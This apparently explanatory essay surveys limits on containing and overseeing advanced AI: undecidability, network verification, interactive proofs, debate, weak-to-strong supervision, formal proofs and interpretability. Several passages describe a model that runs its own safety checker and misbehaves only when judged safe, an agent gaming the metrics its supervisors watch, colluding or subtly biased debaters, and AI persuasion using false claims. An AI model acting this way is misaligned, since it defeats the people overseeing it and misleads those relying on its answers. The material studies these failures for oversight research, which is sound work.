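5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the procedure in the first step cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" reaches its conclusion by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. Strictly containing it would then require a procedure that works for all programs. The paper acknowledges that people can predict some programs, and that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. It also points out that people use their phones even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but it questions whether the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

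In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe a more harmful variant of the program C. Their imaginary AI model contains a copy of the program people use to check whether models are safe. It runs this checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the checker judges that code safe. Nobody is likely to build such a model on purpose, but it shows why a checker is less trustworthy once the system being checked has information about how the checker works.

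### What engineers can prove about particular programs

The theorem concerns all programs at once, but people only need to judge the ones they intend to run. This is the main objection in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, they can work out what a particular program will do without a method that works for every program. For example, we know that a program that searches for whole numbers violating Fermat's last theorem, and stops only if it finds them, will never stop, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

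CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, yet we don't regard people as unpredictable in principle, because they choose which calculations to do, and do so for reasons. Designers could likewise build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that methods for proving programs correct work only for very restricted classes of programs, and that such restrictions would make a machine useless against problems like epidemics and poverty. But a useful machine doesn't have to be provable in every respect. If an insulin pump has a simple component that is proven to limit the dose, the patient will never receive more than the limit, however unpredictable the AI that recommends the doses.

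Melo and colleagues propose a general version of this, in which a judging program inspects each output of the AI model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. As long as the model always stops, the system never releases anything the judge rejects, and nobody has to understand the model. They also show that engineers can build larger systems with guaranteed properties by combining parts that already have them. However, the guarantee may not hold when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent. The loop might never end, and because the judge examines outputs one at a time, it can miss harm done through a series of steps that each look harmless. Halting the agent after a fixed number of steps would solve only the first problem.

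Real computers are impractical to check because they have too many possible states, not because of undecidability, which the theorems prove only for machines with unlimited memory. A machine with *M* bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states. If it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever, so an observer who waited long enough could always find out whether it stops. But with just 300 bits there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. A language model of fixed size also has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts 100 pieces long.

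In practice, then, the obstacle is how long checking takes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that even for finite systems, no general method of checking can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. A sound method never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Safety engineers can work within this limit by giving up completeness. An inspector who grounds every aircraft he has doubts about will ground some safe ones, but passengers can trust the aircraft he clears.

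This approach doesn't yet help much with trained networks, because so few of them would pass. Nobody assembles a language model from proven parts, so people have to analyse whatever weights training produces. A common type of artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if not. A checker may have to allow for both cases at every neuron, so a network with only 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Großmann reports that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For one simplified type of *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, the memory required can also grow exponentially. He adds that these are worst-case results and that particular networks may be much easier to check. Over the past decade, researchers have made good progress with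 tools that verify simpler networks, and they compare these tools at an annual competition, but transformers "remain largely out of reach", according to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025).

Even a faster checker would need an exact description of what to check for. Engineers can define an insulin overdose for a particular patient as a number, but nobody has written an equally exact definition of harmful advice. Until someone does, engineers can prove only that a model will stay within certain narrow limits, not that it will behave well within them.

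### Processes with no shortcut

Sometimes people know every rule that a system follows and still cannot predict its state without running it. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called such a process *computationally irreducible*. To find its state after a million steps, you have to work through all of them or do an equally long calculation. By contrast, anyone can work out where the hands of a clock will be in a million minutes without watching it. Nobody has proved that trained language models are irreducible, but in practice developers run them to find out what they will write.

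In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated whether people could still predict such processes in outline. They used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update together. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

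For each rule, the two physicists looked for a simpler one that would correctly describe blocks of cells while ignoring the detail inside them. Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. They divided its cells into blocks of three, counted a block as black only if all three cells were black, and looked at the pattern only at every third step. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. A solid black stretch therefore loses one block from each end at every step of rule 128, so a stretch of 100 blocks disappears after 50 steps, or 150 steps of rule 146. Anyone can work this out without calculating the individual cells.

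Israeli and Goldenfeld found such descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether the other 16 had no such description or whether their computers were too slow to find one. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argued that the chance of finding a description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

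This result disproves the idea that an irreducible process must be unpredictable in every respect, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictable part will be worth knowing. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110 had been proved irreducible, so there was no proof for rule 146. The simple description the physicists found for rule 110 is almost useless, because it amounts to the fact that one particular pattern of five cells can appear at the start but never afterwards. They also constructed an irreducible automaton with a more informative simple description, but they did so by combining rule 110 with a predictable rule.

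A rough prediction of an AI system's behaviour is useful if it covers the things people care about. Knowing the system's goal sometimes makes such a prediction possible. For example, a thermostat's owner can rely on it to keep a room near 20 degrees in all sorts of weather without knowing when the heating will switch on. Temperature is a reliable summary of the behaviour of trillions of molecules, partly because molecules cannot try to mislead the people measuring it. A capable agent that knew which summaries its supervisors watched could keep those steady and do as it liked in everything the summaries left out.

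### What would settle the question

None of these proofs can show how well people will predict the systems that developers build. The best evidence would come from forecasts that people write down before a new system starts work, such as how likely it is to finish a given task or to ask permission before spending money. The forecasters are well calibrated if the events they rate at 90% happen about 90% of the time. Such forecasts differ from predictions of how quickly AI will improve, which have a poor record.

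Forecasts would have to be both calibrated and more informative than a simple rule, such as assuming that the new system will behave like the last one. As Arbital notes, someone who knows nothing about chess can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. The trend would matter more than any single score. In chess, a wider gap in strength makes the result easier to predict. If the same were true of AI systems doing ordinary work, including how often they break their instructions, defenders of human judgement would have a strong case. If forecasts became steadily worse as the systems improved, supporters of the succession thesis would be right about prediction, though not necessarily about the other tasks of evaluation.

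Like any track record, this one could not rule out rare disasters. It also would not expose a system that behaved as expected until it had a reason to stop. To detect such a system, people would need to identify its goals before its behaviour revealed them. One team could train several models with different hidden goals, and a second team could try to predict what each would do in a situation new to it. If the second team kept succeeding as the models became more capable, people would have some reason to trust its methods with a system whose goals nobody had deliberately trained into it. A proof that a full-sized model never takes one precisely defined dangerous action, on any input, would rule out that action without any forecasting.

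## Whether people can check answers they could not have produced

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. A patient person could multiply two 300-digit primes by hand in a few weeks, but no publicly known method lets today's computers recover two such primes from their product within a human lifetime. The person checking doesn't need to know how anyone found the answer or trust whoever found it.

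*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives a larger example. Suppose Facebook's owner wants to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. If an AI system names such a group, a simple program can confirm it by looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 friendships. Nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300, and three billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of that size.

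Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in early December 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was 96% confident that none exists. He had been slightly more confident before OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture about how slow such searches have to be. If he is wrong, people will be able to find more answers themselves and will be no worse at checking them.

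Claims that something does not exist can be much harder to check than claims that it does. A list of 300 names proves that a group of friends exists, but nobody knows a short way to prove, in general, that no such group exists. A capable adviser will often make claims of this kind, for instance that a program has no security hole or that no cheaper bridge would be safe. People cannot check these claims just by inspecting the answer.

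### Questioning a more powerful machine

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier tests a claim by putting random questions to a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Suppose that a formula has 50 variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the sum of the formula's values over every combination. There are about a quadrillion combinations, so the verifier cannot add them up. The method is easier to follow with two variables. The four values of x + 2y + 3xy are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the correct sum is 9. If a dishonest prover claims that it is 10, the exchange might go like this:

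1. The verifier asks the prover to add up over y only and leave x as an unknown. The correct result is 5x + 2, which gives 2 and 7 for the two values of x, and so a sum of 9. The prover needs an expression that gives 10, so it sends 6x + 2.
2. The verifier confirms that 2 + 8 = 10 and then picks a random number, say x = 4. The prover's expression gives 26, but the correct one gives 22. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie would have survived this step only if the verifier had picked x = 0.
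3. The prover now has to defend 26 as the sum over y when x is 4. The verifier asks for the formula with x = 4 and y left as an unknown. This is really 14y + 4, but the prover needs its two values to add up to 26, so it sends 14y + 6.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 7. The prover's expression gives 104. The verifier works out the original formula for x = 4 and y = 7, gets 102, and has caught the lie.

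For a similar formula with 50 variables, the exchange takes 50 rounds, and the verifier still evaluates the formula only once. If the verifier picks each random number from about a billion possibilities, a false claim has at most a 1 in 20 million chance of passing. By the early 1990s, researchers had shown that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes longer than the age of the universe.

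However, the method depends on the verifier being able to ask about values such as x = 4, although x was supposed to be only 0 or 1. A formula still has a value at x = 4, but an expert who decides whether a contract is fair (1) or unfair (0) would have nothing to judge, because no contract corresponds to 4. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that the classical theorems therefore don't carry over to calculations that consult a database or a person whose inner workings nobody can write down. Other results show that no efficient way of checking can cover every calculation of that kind. This is a serious gap, because most of the work people want from an adviser involves facts about the world or judgements about what is good.

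### Letting two machines argue

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods for a weaker judge to supervise a system that outperforms it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of the best known, *debate*, in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers and narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle what remains. Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices and the debaters disagree about the total. One debater gives a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the other picks the half it considers wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds one invoice is left for the judge to read.

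The judge only has to answer one small question, which can be about a fact in a database or a matter of human judgement. Debate therefore works where classical interactive proofs do not. But it assumes that one of the debaters is truthful. If both prefer the same wrong total, neither will point to the false invoice. A dishonest debater can also build an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, and later versions of debate solve it only under extra assumptions.

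Guan and colleagues' method doesn't require the model to be truthful. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking another, which can't be done with a human witness. A lying model can't adapt its later answers to its earlier ones, because the restored state contains no record of them. The method works for *robust* conclusions, meaning ones that would stay the same even if a small share of the supporting facts were wrong. Suppose a model reads thousands of company records and concludes that the company routinely underpaid its staff, and that this conclusion could be false only if more than 5% of the model's readings were false. The verifier then needs an expert to check only 60 randomly chosen records. If the conclusion is false, the chance of finding at least one false reading is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

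In a test with a program that recognizes handwritten digits, the verifier consulted the program about 76 times to check calculations that had consulted it up to 67 million times. The protocol let a lie go undetected less than once in a trillion attempts. But the prover took about 60 times as long as the original calculation, and the guarantee no longer holds if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. The guarantee also doesn't cover conclusions that depend on a single decisive fact, such as a forged signature.

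### When every statement is true

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debater that must show that a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and everything the debater says is accurate. But it chooses its evidence to suggest that the damage came from neglected maintenance, which nobody asked it to establish.

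They prove a mathematical version of this. The debater in their model reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent challenges any report that looks too far from the truth. Small errors are unavoidable, so the opponent has to tolerate them. A debater that shifts every report slightly in one direction, within that tolerance, still wins almost as often. The amount of hidden information it conveys grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift's size.

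For the simplest calculations Holland and colleagues consider, the permitted shading is under 0.05 percentage points, and by a rough estimate the debater would need about two million rounds to convey one yes-or-no fact. The opponent can also average its checks over many rounds. With 100 rounds, it can detect a consistent bias one-tenth as large as the smallest a single check can detect. The danger is probably greater in debates held in ordinary language, where a debater has far more freedom over emphasis and order, and nobody can measure its bias so exactly. Holland and colleagues proved their results mathematically and did not test human judges.

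*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) gives some idea of how well people resist machine arguments. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by an average of 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

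Much of the AI systems' advantage came from volume. They wrote almost 300 words per message, with hardly any delay, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to about 50 words per message and made it wait a minute and a half before replying, it made only 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the average shift had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9.

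These participants had no opponent to point out errors and no particular duty to look for them, so a judge in a well-run debate should do better. But people clearly shouldn't treat feeling convinced as a check that an answer is correct. The study also suggests an easy precaution, which is to limit how much an AI adviser may write and give the judge time to look things up.

### Experiments with weaker supervisors

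Researchers can't yet test whether people can supervise a superintelligence, so they test pairs with a smaller gap in ability. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model label examples, with many mistakes, and then trained a much larger model on those labels to see whether it would copy the mistakes or use what it had already learned to outperform the small model. They measured how much of the performance gap the larger model closed. For example, if the small model gets 60% right, and the large model gets 90% right when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has closed half the gap.

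Researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, and it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. To achieve this, they had to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The results show that a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor, but GPT-4 had no incentive to exploit the supervisor's mistakes.

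Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in 2024, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones. They compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. When the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, judges did better with debate on every kind of task. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a passage that the judges could not. On questions in mathematics, logic and programming, where the judges lacked ability rather than information, debate had mixed results compared with judging alone. A superintelligent adviser would have both more information and more ability than its judges, but the experiments support debate mainly as a remedy for missing information.

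Joshua Engels and colleagues measured in 2025 how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They rated models on a scale like the one used in chess and had weaker models try to oversee stronger ones in four games. They also calculated how well oversight might work through a chain in which people supervise a slightly more capable system and each system supervises the next. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about spotting liars), 10.0% in finding flaws deliberately hidden in code and 9.4% in a wargame. Success rates were lower still for stronger systems. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about 9%, so debate seems to help the weaker side in a way the other games do not. Oversight in debate would still fail nearly half the time at that gap.

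More recent work has moved from single answers to agents that take many actions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weak overseers score each action an agent proposes, along with a safe alternative such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from those of the safe alternative, the larger its penalty. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

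*U* − *λ*Δ,

where *U* is the agent's own score for the action, Δ is the total penalty and *λ* controls how cautious the system is. After a harmful action *λ* rises, and after a harmless one it falls slightly. With a target of 5% harmful actions, each harmful action raises *λ* 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it, which keeps the long-run rate near the target. In tests on repairing software and playing text games, the actual rates closely matched the targets, even when the software agent was deliberately working against its overseers.

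The guarantee holds without any assumption about how capable the agent is. But *λ* rises only if someone recognizes each harmful action afterwards, and a more capable agent might cause hidden harm.

### A counterexample anyone can check

AI-written mathematics is a more realistic test than any of these experiments, because machines have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came from work by the AI system Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that turn each point (x, y, z) into another point by adding and multiplying. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends any two points very close to it to different places. The conjecture is that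 if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map sends any two points to different places, however far apart they are.

The counterexample consists of three formulas, which give the three coordinates of the new point:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that the formulas give the same result for two different points. At (0, 0, −1/4), x and y are zero, so the only term left is the z in the first formula, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so the result is again (−1/4, 0, 0).

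The checker also has to confirm that the determinant is the same everywhere. Very close to (0, 0, 0), the map is almost exactly (z, y, 2x), whose determinant is −2. Expanding the determinant for a general point produces many terms, and all of them cancel except −2. This is tedious by hand, but algebra software does it in a moment. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement.

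Finding the map was far harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explained why a blind search would probably have failed. For a general map of this kind, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant must equal zero, and each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians knew the counterexample was right before they understood why it existed. People later found a geometric explanation for most of what had looked like coincidence. The map comes from multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. A cubic expression with three linear factors can be split in three ways into one factor and a pair, and the map does send a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place as the other two. Tao still had no fully satisfying explanation for one step.

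### What a proof checker leaves to people

The proof that VP differs from VNP is harder to check because it shows that something is impossible, so there is no example to test. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. In a larger table, the permanent adds every product that takes one entry from each row and column, and the determinant subtracts half of those products instead of adding them. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in several thousand operations, even though the table has about 2.4 quintillion such products.

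The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, by Anthropic's proof, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3))

steps for an *n*-by-*n* table, where *c* is some positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. The power *n*ᵏ equals 2^(*k* log *n*), and however large *k* is, *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) overtakes *k* log *n* once *n* is big enough. The claim covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, so no amount of testing particular tables could confirm it.

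Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, names no human author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs exactly. Its software breaks a proof down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The result does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or on whether the writer is honest. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than mathematicians normally demand of a journal article.

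But Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, and people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the conjecture would have a trivial proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept it. 新智元 pointed out that when Anthropic published its proof, no mathematician had yet checked it, and someone still had to make sure that the Lean version had not dropped a condition or changed a definition.

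Checking a formal proof can take much less work than reading all of it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, which is about 13 million lines long. A program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in the community's mathematics library and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean has had bugs that a determined agent could exploit to "prove" something false, so Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. He had an AI agent pick out every line that was not a definition or a proof, then read the roughly 100 lines it found, relying on the agent not to miss any. He also reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed the code of the Lean version used and found no such bugs.

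Some arguments are easy for people to follow but hard to put into Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out of his written proof. The step is that a computer can compare some strings of digits and combine the results reasonably quickly. Proving this in Lean requires describing a basic computing machine in complete detail.

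### Correct but not understood

A proof can pass every check without anyone learning why the theorem is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds that the company's system had solved under 10% of the problems it tried. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the proof-checking software Lean had certified the proof, but that apparently no human yet understood it, and that the same was true of almost all the others. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent most of her career working towards a proof of the conjecture. She called the paper's central construction "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

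Even careful reading may not bring understanding. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that his adviser gave him a difficult handwritten proof in 1985, when he was a graduate student. He spent many hours checking every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

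*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes how STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, changed its rules partly because AI makes it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The proof checker Lean can establish that a theorem is true but not that its author understands it, and a good video explanation may still describe a false theorem. An author could rehearse an explanation written by AI, so live questions would be a better test of understanding.

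Whether people need to understand a result depends on what they want to do with it. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct can rely on the proof checker. Someone who wants to extend the proof, or to judge whether the same idea would break a cipher, has to know how it works. Machines can sometimes help with this. In November, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, and credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas. They carefully verified the work themselves, then simplified it so others could follow it.

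### Tasks without a checker

Mathematics is unusual because people can state exactly what they want and a program can confirm that they have it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the checks available across fields. Formal proofs are at the top, followed by software tests and physical measurements. Human judgement is much lower, and a model's opinion of its own work is at the bottom. Of the 24 AI research systems they examined, 83% had publicly available code, but only 38% had publicly available records of the kind needed to repeat a run. There was an explanation of how results had been checked for novelty for 38% of the systems.

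Physical experiments help, but somebody still has to interpret the results. The team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether the lab had identified them correctly. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell good results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

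Other questions have no agreed check. Suppose a government asks a superintelligent adviser whether a new pension law would be fair to people born fifty years from now. Officials could check the adviser's arithmetic, look up the statistics it quotes, and ask a rival system for objections. But no measurement would settle what fairness requires, and the law's economic effects would appear too late to help with the decision, so the officials would have to rely partly on the adviser's track record.

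Researchers could plant errors to measure how far people's ability to check answers extends. A capable model would argue for the wrong answer to some questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. Researchers would then repeat the test with stronger models and the same human judges, using debate, tools and limits on length. Forecasting questions would work well because nobody can look up the answers until later. In mathematics, researchers could put a subtle mistake into one formal definition in ten and see how often experts notice. If people kept catching most of the errors as the models improved, even in fields without proof checkers, that would be strong evidence that they can check answers they couldn't have produced. If people caught most of the errors only in mathematics and code, they could rely on checking only where they can say exactly what a correct answer is.

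## Whether people can follow how a machine reasons

People can check a proof without knowing how a machine found it, but many answers can't be checked this way. Officials who ask a machine adviser about a pension law will want to know the reasons for its opinion. They might fail to follow its reasoning because it uses ideas people cannot understand (the strong reading of "beyond human reason") or only because there is too much of it to go through (the weak reading). Researchers can investigate this directly in two ways.

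A network's *activations* are the numbers it calculates while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same after training, activations change with every input. If a network has 80 layers and each produces 5,000 numbers for every piece of a word, an answer of 1,000 pieces involves 400 million activations. Everything that influences the answer passes through these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

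The other source of evidence is the model's written reasoning. Anyone can read it, but it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Doctors have a similar choice of evidence. A patient's account is easy to understand but may leave out how much he drinks, while a blood test can reveal the drinking only if the laboratory knows what to look for.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to use human ideas. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, which makes it a better place to look for ideas that people don't have. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. People and AlphaZero had arrived at many of the same ideas separately, presumably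 because those ideas help to win games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. The weighted total then measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Their search had four steps:

1. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers recorded its activations along the line it preferred and along lines it rejected. They used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced ones.
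2. An algorithm looked for the simplest weights that separated the preferred line from the rejected ones. Suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 1) in a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives totals of 5 and 1, which is enough to tell them apart.
3. The researchers tested whether they could teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. This student trained on some of the positions and then attempted others. The test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
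4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from human games did, using 17,184 positions from each. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teaching test and 17 or 18 would also pass the test of novelty.

Four of the world's strongest grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

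| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, but the tests were short. They solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before, which raised the group's total from 13 out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Practice with any of AlphaZero's positions might also have helped. The researchers checked for this practice effect with the student network, which learned much more from positions illustrating a concept than from random ones.

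The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a black pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The extra move provokes the pawn's advance, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked. This player found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. Another player did worse after a lesson on gaining space while a pawn down, and rejected AlphaZero's move because it seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn.

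Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which ideas it considers relevant to a position, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. On this evidence, AlphaZero is more like a brilliant, unorthodox player than an alien mind.

The study is therefore modest evidence against the strong reading in chess. It shows that people can learn, from just a few examples, some of the concepts a superhuman machine uses. But the method was unlikely to find a concept that people cannot learn, because it eliminated every concept the student network failed to learn and could detect only concepts that a single weighted total can represent. Most of the eliminated concepts were probably useless, for instance because they applied to just one position, but any that were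 too difficult to teach would have been eliminated too. A grandmaster's failure to learn a concept from four examples is also weak evidence that nobody could ever learn it.

### What the activations of language models reveal

A single activation in a language model may help represent many unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as distress or the idea that the conversation is a test.

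Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes how researchers used features to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two options each. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got only 48.1% right. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a feature for refusing requests, and that together these kept the model from attending to the correct option. When they turned down the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, so this one feature was responsible for most of the errors. This is a good explanation because the researchers used it to correctly predict what would happen when they intervened.

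Some of what researchers find inside models does look foreign. People count by going up one at a time, but in a study listed on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of an Anthropic research team, a model relied on geometric structure in its activations to do a counting task. The researchers could describe this method with ordinary geometry, so people can evidently understand some reasoning that is unlike their own.

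The amount of material is a greater obstacle. According to the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole message before looking for features. In one example, a user asks a small open model for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest features for individual pieces of text concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest feature for the whole message was one for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a message 77% of the time. Averaging makes the description easier to read by leaving out details, but some of those details matter. The averaged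 features were worse at picking out one message from a group of ten, with a success rate of 74% against 95%.

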